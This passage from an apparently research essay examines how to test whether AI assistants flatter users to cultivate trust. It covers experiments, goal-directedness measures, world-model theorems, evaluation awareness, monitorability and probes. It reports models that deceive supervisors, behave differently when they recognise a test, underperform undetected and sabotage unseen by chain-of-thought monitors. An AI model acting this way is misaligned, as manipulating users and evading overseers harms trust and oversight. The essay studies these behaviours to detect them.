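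*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers an alternative, a rating scale that its developers validated on chatbots they had made either more or less sycophantic. GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could all use it to tell the two kinds apart. Human or model judges should see the replies without the added facts about trust, so that their expectations do not bias their ratings.

### Varying the price of ingratiation

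Even a carefully controlled test can miss a trust-seeking assistant if the tester tries only one situation. In the two-reply example, the assistants with $w = 0$ and $w = 0.2$ both send the candid reply. Holding the user's trust fixed changes neither assistant's reply, so the test cannot distinguish them.

The assistant with $w = 0.2$ is candid because ingratiation lowers task success by 0.10, while the extra trust adds only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ to its utility. The table shows the results for different losses in task success. Each entry gives the better reply, then the utilities of the candid and ingratiating replies, in that order.

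| Loss of task success | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.2$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Candid (0.80, 0.60) | Candid (0.92, 0.78) | Candid (1.10, 1.05) |
| 0.10 | Candid (0.80, 0.70) | Candid (0.92, 0.88) | Ingratiating (1.10, 1.15) |
| 0.05 | Candid (0.80, 0.75) | Ingratiating (0.92, 0.93) | Ingratiating (1.10, 1.20) |

When the penalty for ingratiation is 0.05, the assistant with $w = 0.2$ switches to ingratiation, which yields 0.93 compared with 0.92 for candor. The assistant with $w = 0$ does not switch. If the tester fixes trust at 0.9, the candid reply yields 0.98 and the assistant with $w = 0.2$ becomes candid again. The test detects the intention only because the lower penalty led the assistant to act on it.

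An assistant in this example flatters when the penalty for flattery is below $0.3w$. A tester could estimate $w$ by finding the penalty at which the assistant stops flattering and dividing it by 0.3. For a real model, the tester would also need the model's estimate of how much flattery increases trust.

Reducing the utility an assistant loses by flattering doesn't show whether it values trust unless the tester also holds trust fixed. Suppose another assistant gives no weight to trust but gives a weight of 0.2 to whether the user finds the reply pleasant, which has probability 0.6 for a candid reply and 0.9 for an ingratiating one. It has the same utilities as the trust-seeking assistant with $w = 0.2$, so it also switches to flattery when the loss falls below 0.06. The tester should therefore measure this threshold both with and without the added fact that holds trust fixed. With that fact,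 the threshold falls from 0.06 to zero for the trust-seeking assistant but stays at 0.06 for the other, because the user still enjoys the praise.

With a real model, the tester could vary how much flattery harms the user by changing how serious the mistake in the spreadsheet is. Praising a sheet with a misspelt heading does very little harm, while praising one with a wrong tax rate could do a lot. The model's choice depends on its own estimate of the harm, so the tester should check that the model ranks the mistakes in the intended order. When the harm is very small, even an assistant with $w = 0$ may flatter occasionally, because small errors of judgement can change its choice.

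### Experiments on future contact, memory and stakes

Recent experiments have varied several parts of this test, but not together. The experiments on future contact mostly use games in which players gain from cooperating over many rounds but can do better in any single round by not cooperating.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the probability that a game would end after each round. As it rose from 10% to 25%, the rate at which a Gemini model resumed cooperating after exploiting its opponent fell from 20.2% to 12.8%. At 75%, the model never cooperated. An OpenAI model's rate of resuming cooperation instead rose from 33% to 56% as the game became more likely to end, and at 75% it always cooperated.

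The OpenAI model's behaviour is a problem for the behavioural definition, which counts any change of policy. A model that cooperated to protect its reputation should have cooperated less as its reputation lost value. A test for trust should therefore specify the direction of the change in advance. Only a fall in ingratiation when trust no longer matters would suggest that the model had been flattering to cultivate trust.

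*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the design proposed here. It compares 21 versions of open models from seven families, at successive stages of training. In one set of tests, the models received identical records of past play but different instructions about the future. Their choices depended on whether the instructions described a final round or possible further interaction. Language models can therefore respond to a single stated fact about future contact, though the tests measured cooperation, not flattery.

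In the paper's main result, showing models the last forty rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 8 percentage points in models trained on demonstrations, 11 points in models with further training on preferences or rewards, and only about 1 point in models without either kind of training. A tester who changes the future a model expects should therefore keep the visible history the same.

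Memory also affects sycophancy directly. Jain and Park collected two weeks of interactions from 38 users and gave models this context in various forms. A memory profile of the user was associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found more sycophancy with these systems than when the models read the earlier chat itself. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember.

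These results do not show that the models valued long relationships more. Memory gave them more information about the user, which makes it easier to agree with that user whatever the reason for agreeing. To test for trust, a researcher would have to keep the remembered facts constant and change only whether the user would return.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varies the pressure on the model, including whether the user or the AI has the higher status. One of its prompts asks the model not to let the user down with a wrong answer. A tester could use this prompt to raise the apparent stakes, but it also changes the user's tone.

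*LH-Deception* (2025) is the only one of these experiments to measure trust as it develops. It put 11 models through long series of tasks under a simulated supervisor whose trust could rise or fall. Deception reduced the supervisor's trust, and some models that seemed honest in short tests deceived the supervisor in the long ones. Trust was an outcome, so the experiment shows how deception affects trust but not whether the models acted for the sake of trust. The results suggest running the test over long interactions as well as on single replies.

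In *CoopEval* (2026), models' explanations of their choices often referred to trust or strategic influence when players met repeatedly or had reputations, but hardly ever under other arrangements. This shows that a model can connect future contact with trust when a game makes the connection obvious. A model's stated reason may not be its actual one, but a tester could use such explanations to check that the model has understood the added fact.

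None of these experiments settles the user's trust and then measures flattery, so the proposed test still lacks a direct result.

### Measures of goal-directedness

The equivalence theorem assumes an agent that is optimal under every intervention. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is close enough to this because it adapts to a wide range of tasks. More recent work on *goal-directedness* gives reason to doubt their argument.

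Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its capabilities in pursuit of a given goal. Their formula is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's actual performance, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the performance of random choices, and the maximum is the best that a model with the same capabilities could do. A score of 1 means full use of its capabilities, 0 means no better than random and a negative score means worse than random.

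The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. They also tested each part of the task separately and used those results to estimate what the model could have achieved. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

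Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when this was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, even though most then built worse towers. A model that skips a second measurement may also fail to work out what settled trust implies for its reply. The test for trust would then find no change in the reply, even if trust had been a reason for it.

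Prompts also affected effort. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when it was told to "really go for it" and worse when it was told that its answer didn't matter. Telling a model that the user will never return could reduce its effort in the same way. It might write less of everything, including praise, and so appear to have lost a reason to flatter. The tester can check for this by measuring how often the model finds the mistake. If the model was flattering to gain trust, removing that reason should make it more helpful as well as less flattering.

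*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a method that does not assume optimal behaviour. For a given utility function, it models how agents at every level of competence at maximising that function would behave, with as few other assumptions as possible. A system is goal-directed towards the utility function to the extent that one of these models predicts its behaviour. An analyst could use this to test whether an assistant's replies are better explained by a utility function that includes only solved tasks or one that also includes trust. If the assistant is always candid at a price of 0.10, $w = 0$ and $w = 0.2$ explain its behaviour equally well. If it stays candid at 0.05 too, $w = 0$ is the better explanation, so this method also depends on varying the price.

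Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues measured only goals stated in the prompt, and note that models may also have goals from training. A goal of winning trust would probably come from training. An analyst can still apply their formula to the goal of solving the task, once with the ordinary prompt and once with trust settled. In the original two-reply example, random replies solve 75% of tasks and the best reply solves 80%. The assistant with $w = 0.5$ solves 70% with the ordinary prompt, for a score of −1, and 80% once trust is settled, for a score of 1. An assistant that was merely careless and chose its replies at random would score 0 both times.

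## What behaviour and internal evidence cannot settle

If a model keeps flattering a user after learning that the user's trust is settled, the test detects no intention to win that trust. Any trust the flattery brings may still not be incidental, because the model may have acquired the habit of flattering because trust earned reward during training.

### Habits that training selected

Suppose a developer trains two models on the two-reply example with $w = 0.5$, and both end up sending the ingratiating reply. The first, a planner, predicts what each reply would achieve and picks the better one. The second, a habitual flatterer, has just learned to praise. When the prompt guarantees the user's trust, the planner switches to the candid reply, while the flatterer keeps praising. By the behavioural definition, only the planner intended to win trust.

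The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin in front of it is a real case of this kind. Ward and colleagues are right that it did not intend to get the coin. But its training had rewarded getting coins, and it learned to run to the end of the level because that was where the coins were.

An AI can cultivate trust because trust was useful in training or because the model itself uses trust as a means. The first is true if training would have produced different behaviour had trust not affected reward, and the second if the model would act differently once its reply no longer affected trust. A tester can check the second by changing the prompt, but checking the first requires a developer to train another copy with a path-specific objective that holds trust at a baseline. In the example, this copy would learn to be candid, which would show that training had selected the habitual flatterer's praise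 for the trust it won. If the copy flattered too, something else had produced the habit, such as a reward for pleasantness or the text the model first learned from.

To predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, we mostly need to know its own reasons. Suppose each model discovers that a figure it gave last week was wrong. Admitting the mistake would have the same effects as the candid reply, and covering it up would have the same effects as the ingratiating one. The planner covers it up. The habitual flatterer has learned only to praise, so we have little reason to expect it to do the same. The flatterer is also less able to adapt. If both models move to a firm of auditors who distrust praise, the planner can learn this and become candid, while the flatterer keeps praising them.

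The training process matters more to someone deciding what to repair or whom to hold responsible. A developer who rewarded a model for high ratings can't answer a complaint about flattery by showing that the model had no plan, and the next model will probably flatter users too unless the reward changes. The distinction between the two models makes no difference to a user in the original situation, because both send the same reply and the user ends up equally trusting.

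### What capable agents must know

A second problem arises when the AI understands the situation differently from the tester. Ward and colleagues state that an observer can infer an agent's intentions only if the observer's causal model corresponds to the agent's own. Suppose an AI has no concept of trust and flatters users so that they will describe their problems fully. If told that "the user has decided to rely on the assistant", it might expect a full description anyway and stop flattering. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the AI had flattered users to gain their trust, an intention it could not have had without a concept of trust.

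Ward and colleagues answer this worry with a theorem about capable agents from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). The theorem concerns an agent that has to choose well after its environment changes in a known way, without any chance to experiment. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. According to the theorem, if an agent chooses optimally after every change of a certain simple kind, then in almost every environment an observer could use its choices to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that affects its utility, along with the probabilities. The proof works by mixing different changes in varying proportions and finding where the agent's decision switches.

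The two-reply example can illustrate the method. Tell the assistant with $w = 0.5$ that the user's trust is already settled at 0.9 with probability $p$, and that otherwise the reply affects trust as usual. The candid reply is then worth $1.10 + 0.15p$ and the ingratiating reply 1.15, so an optimal assistant switches to candour at $p = 1/3$. An observer who knows $w$ and the success rates can work backwards from the switch. If the assistant expects praise to raise the probability of trust by $\Delta$, then at that point

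$$0.5 \times (1 - p) \times \Delta = 0.10,$$

which gives $\Delta = 0.3$. The assistant's behaviour has revealed how strongly it expects praise to affect trust.

Real models are not optimal, and Richens and Everitt also prove a version of their result for agents that fall short by a limited amount. When the shortfall is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may omit weak causal links. In the example, an assistant that was always candid would score within 0.05 of the best possible score for any $p$. Staying within that margin therefore doesn't show that an assistant knows praise affects trust at all.

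A more basic obstacle to using this theorem for trust is that Richens and Everitt prove it only for decisions that do not affect utility by changing the environment, such as classifying an image. An assistant's reply does change the user's trust, so the proof does not cover it. They expect the result to extend to such decisions, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents whose actions change the world. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of subgoals, and show how to extract the probabilities of its environment from its choices. For trust, their method would amount to asking the agent to praise users many times and to commit in advance to winning trust either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the agent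 changes its commitment indicates how often it expects praise to work. If the agent's success rate is always within a fraction $\delta$ of the best possible for goals of up to $n$ subgoals, the error in an extracted probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose $\delta = 0.1$ and the probabilities of trust are the usual 0.9 after praise and 0.6 after candour. For an agent that can handle 50 subgoals, the errors are at most 0.06 and 0.10, so its choices must reflect that praise wins more trust. For an agent that can handle only five, the bounds are 0.22 and 0.37, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent distinguishes the two replies.

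That version assumes an agent that never randomises and observes everything relevant, but an assistant can't observe trust directly. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows randomness and hidden variables, and requires good performance only on average instead of on every goal. Imperfect competence may be less of a problem in practice than the worst case suggests. In simulated worlds with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed some goals completely, and still recovered fairly accurate models from them.

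Narrow competence is a harder problem to solve. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent distinguishes between states if its goals never depend on the difference. A model could be excellent at programming and law without needing to represent what makes a user trust it. Training only for immediate outcomes raises the same problem. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for such outcomes without learning a model of its environment, and that its choices then put no useful limits on estimates of the environment's probabilities. An assistant trained on separate ratings of each response is in a similar position, so the habitual flatterer might do very well in training without any model of trust.

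An agent can meet all the conditions without knowing everything that the definitions of intention use. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If trust and good mood always change together, the agent need not know whether the mood produces the trust. Nayebi proves that an agent's choices can reveal the effect of each action but not, in general, what would have happened in the same case under a different action. Ward and colleagues' definition for particular settings depends on these counterfactuals.

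Finally, these results recover a model from an agent whose goal the observer already knows. Richens and colleagues compare this with planning, which uses a model and a goal to find the right behaviour, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses behaviour and a model to find the goal. In each case, two of the three determine the third, but with a trained assistant we have only the behaviour. A switch at $p = 1/3$ shows that $w$ multiplied by $\Delta$ is 0.15. An assistant that gives trust a weight of 0.5 and expects praise to add 0.3 would switch there, and so would one with a weight of 0.3 and an expected gain of 0.5. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

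### Models that recognise a test

Frontier language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The rate varies by model and test. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being evaluated so often.

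A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, and the evidence for changed behaviour is weaker than the evidence for recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it believes it is observed and when it believes it is not. The paper also cites a study which found that awareness expressed in a model's reasoning had limited effect on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly distinguishes *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, from *oversight gaming*, which also requires the model to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation.

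Those results are mildly reassuring, but the studies did not measure flattery, which a model could easily reduce when it suspects a test. Even a small effect could mislead a test for trust, because adding a sentence saying that the user's trust is settled may make the exchange look artificial. Suppose a habitual flatterer praises the user in 60% of replies when it suspects nothing and in 10% when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 20% of ordinary prompts and in 50% of prompts with the added sentence. Adding the sentence would then reduce its praise from 50% of replies to 35%, which could be mistaken for evidence that it flatters to win trust.

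| | Ordinary prompt | Trust settled |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test | 20% | 50% |
| Flatters | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50% | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% |

Flattery falls by 15 percentage points although trust plays no part in it, so the tester would wrongly infer an intention to cultivate trust. The tester could equally miss a real intention. If a planner recognises every version of the prompt as a test and is candid throughout, the tester will see no flattery.

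A tester can reduce the first error by choosing control sentences that arouse as much suspicion as the sentence about trust. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this suspicion by estimating how reliably a model recognises evaluations and how easily models can recognise a particular benchmark as one. The second error is harder to fix, since a tester who sees only candid replies can't tell whether the model would also be candid with real users.

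The testers' trust may matter too. A model might be candid only during tests because testers who trust it will approve its release. The testers' diagram would then need a node for their own trust, and the test would have to hold that trust fixed too. The obvious way to do this would be to tell the model that its release is already certain, but the model might well take that as another sign of a test.

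### Stated reasoning

Many current models write out a *chain of thought* before they reply. If a model reasons that praise will keep a user from checking its work and then praises the user, the tester has evidence that comparing replies could not provide. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what led to the reply. A related and more practical property is *monitorability*, or how well someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour.

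OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its own chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

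OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade. It found no sign that the model was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But chain-of-thought monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, so the decline does not depend entirely on instructions to evade. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial". Forkast reports that monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor. That result is somewhat encouraging for a test that compares replies, though a flattering reply looks much the same whatever the model's reason for giving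 it.

When a model is less monitorable, its failure to mention trust is weaker evidence that it isn't seeking trust. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model seeks trust or doesn't, and that only a trust-seeking model would ever mention winning trust as an aim. If a trust-seeking model mentioned it 80% of the time, finding no mention would lower the probability of trust-seeking from 50% to 17%. If it mentioned it only 40% of the time, the probability would fall only to 38%. Nobody has measured these rates for trust-seeking in Astra, and measuring them would require models already known to seek trust.

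A mention of trust in the model's reasoning isn't conclusive either, because a model may write a plausible reason that didn't influence its reply. OpenAI's monitorability results concern what a monitor can detect, not whether the written reasoning causes the behaviour. To test that, a researcher could delete the sentences about trust, let the model continue from the edited reasoning, and check whether the flattery stops. If it continues, the model may still be acting to gain trust without writing that down. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

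### Representations inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They often train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts some fact from those numbers, such as whether the user is wary. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test this, researchers change the activations that carry the information and check whether the model behaves as if the fact had changed.

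Richens and Everitt describe a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had seen only lists of moves, but researchers used a probe to find a representation of the board that it had learned. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. This confirmed that the model used the representation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a similar 2025 experiment, in which changing a model's activations weakened its evaluation-aware behaviour and made its outputs more like those in deployment. A tester could use the same technique to make a trust test less recognisable, provided that the change did not also affect how much the model flatters.

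Trust would be harder to study than an Othello board, because a probe can be trained against the board's exact state, while a user's trust has to be estimated from what the user writes or does. If trusting users in the training examples are also cheerful, the probe may learn to detect cheerfulness. Richens and colleagues also point out that when a probe is trained on labelled examples, the knowledge may lie partly in the probe instead of the model.

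Even a perfect probe for the user's current trust, confirmed by intervention, would not show that trust is useful to the model. Suppose a model has learned the rule "praise users who seem wary". If researchers edit the model's representation of a wary user so that the user appears trusting, the model stops praising them. The edit shows that the model responds to trust, but the model makes no prediction about what its praise will achieve. In the diagram, this response to trust is only an information link, not a path from the reply to trust.

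To find that path inside a model, researchers would have to locate its prediction of the user's trust *after* each possible reply. They could then change only that prediction. If the planner expected the candid reply to win as much trust as praise, it would send the candid reply. The model that follows the rule about wary users makes no such prediction, so researchers would find nothing to change.

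Evidence that a model intends to win trust would not show what it wants the trust for. An honest adviser also predicts whether users will believe its advice. Researchers would have to identify what the model expects trust to lead to, such as users following correct advice, better ratings or less checking, and alter each expectation in turn. If the model stopped seeking trust once it expected trusting users to check its work just as carefully, that would be strong evidence that it had valued trust for reducing the checks. This is considerably harder than the Othello experiment, which altered a representation of the current state of a board, because researchers would have to find and alter a prediction about another person, and then the role of that prediction in a plan.

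Richens and colleagues warn more generally that researchers may be arguing in a circle if they take sensible behaviour after an edit as proof that an AI has a causal model of the world, because expecting it to adapt sensibly already assumes that it has one. The risk is smaller for a narrow claim, such as that a particular edit reduces flattery and an equally large edit elsewhere does not.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

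The claim that an AI wins human trust only incidentally can be about its objective, its reasons, or its present or future behaviour, and evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. Carey's graphical criterion can show that an objective gives no incentive to win trust, if the diagram is accurate. But his thesis contains no experiments on AI systems, and a trained model, like the CoinRun agent, may not pursue the objective that its developer rewarded. An accounting assistant rewarded only for solving tasks could learn to pursue trust if the replies that solved the problem in training always won the user's trust too.

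Claims about the future are the hardest to support because developers retrain models, give them memory and use them for longer tasks, any of which can create an incentive that was absent during testing. Given the theorems on world models, an agent that becomes good at long tasks involving people will probably have to learn what affects their trust. A model that flatters out of habit could then acquire the knowledge it needs to plan how to win trust, although that knowledge would not mean it aims to do so. In a revision to the Astra system card, OpenAI noted that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

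| Claim | Evidence it needs | How far that evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| The objective gives no incentive to win trust | A correct diagram with no path from the reply through trust to reward | The proof is complete for a single decision, but evidence about how trust affects ratings, return visits and delegation is thin |
| The model responds to trust | Replies that change with the user's trust when mood, experience and wording stay the same | Existing methods could supply it, but the experiments described so far varied future contact, memory or wording, not trust alone |
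| The model intends to win trust | Less flattery when trust is settled, with controls for suspicion of a test, and the same result from changing the model's prediction of trust | Behavioural demonstrations exist for other outcomes, and internal interventions for simpler representations such as a game board |
| The model will not come to do so | No incentive at any later stage of training or use, repeated tests as the model changes, and a reliable account of which goals training produces | Developers can repeat the tests, but no theorem or experiment described here rules out a later change |
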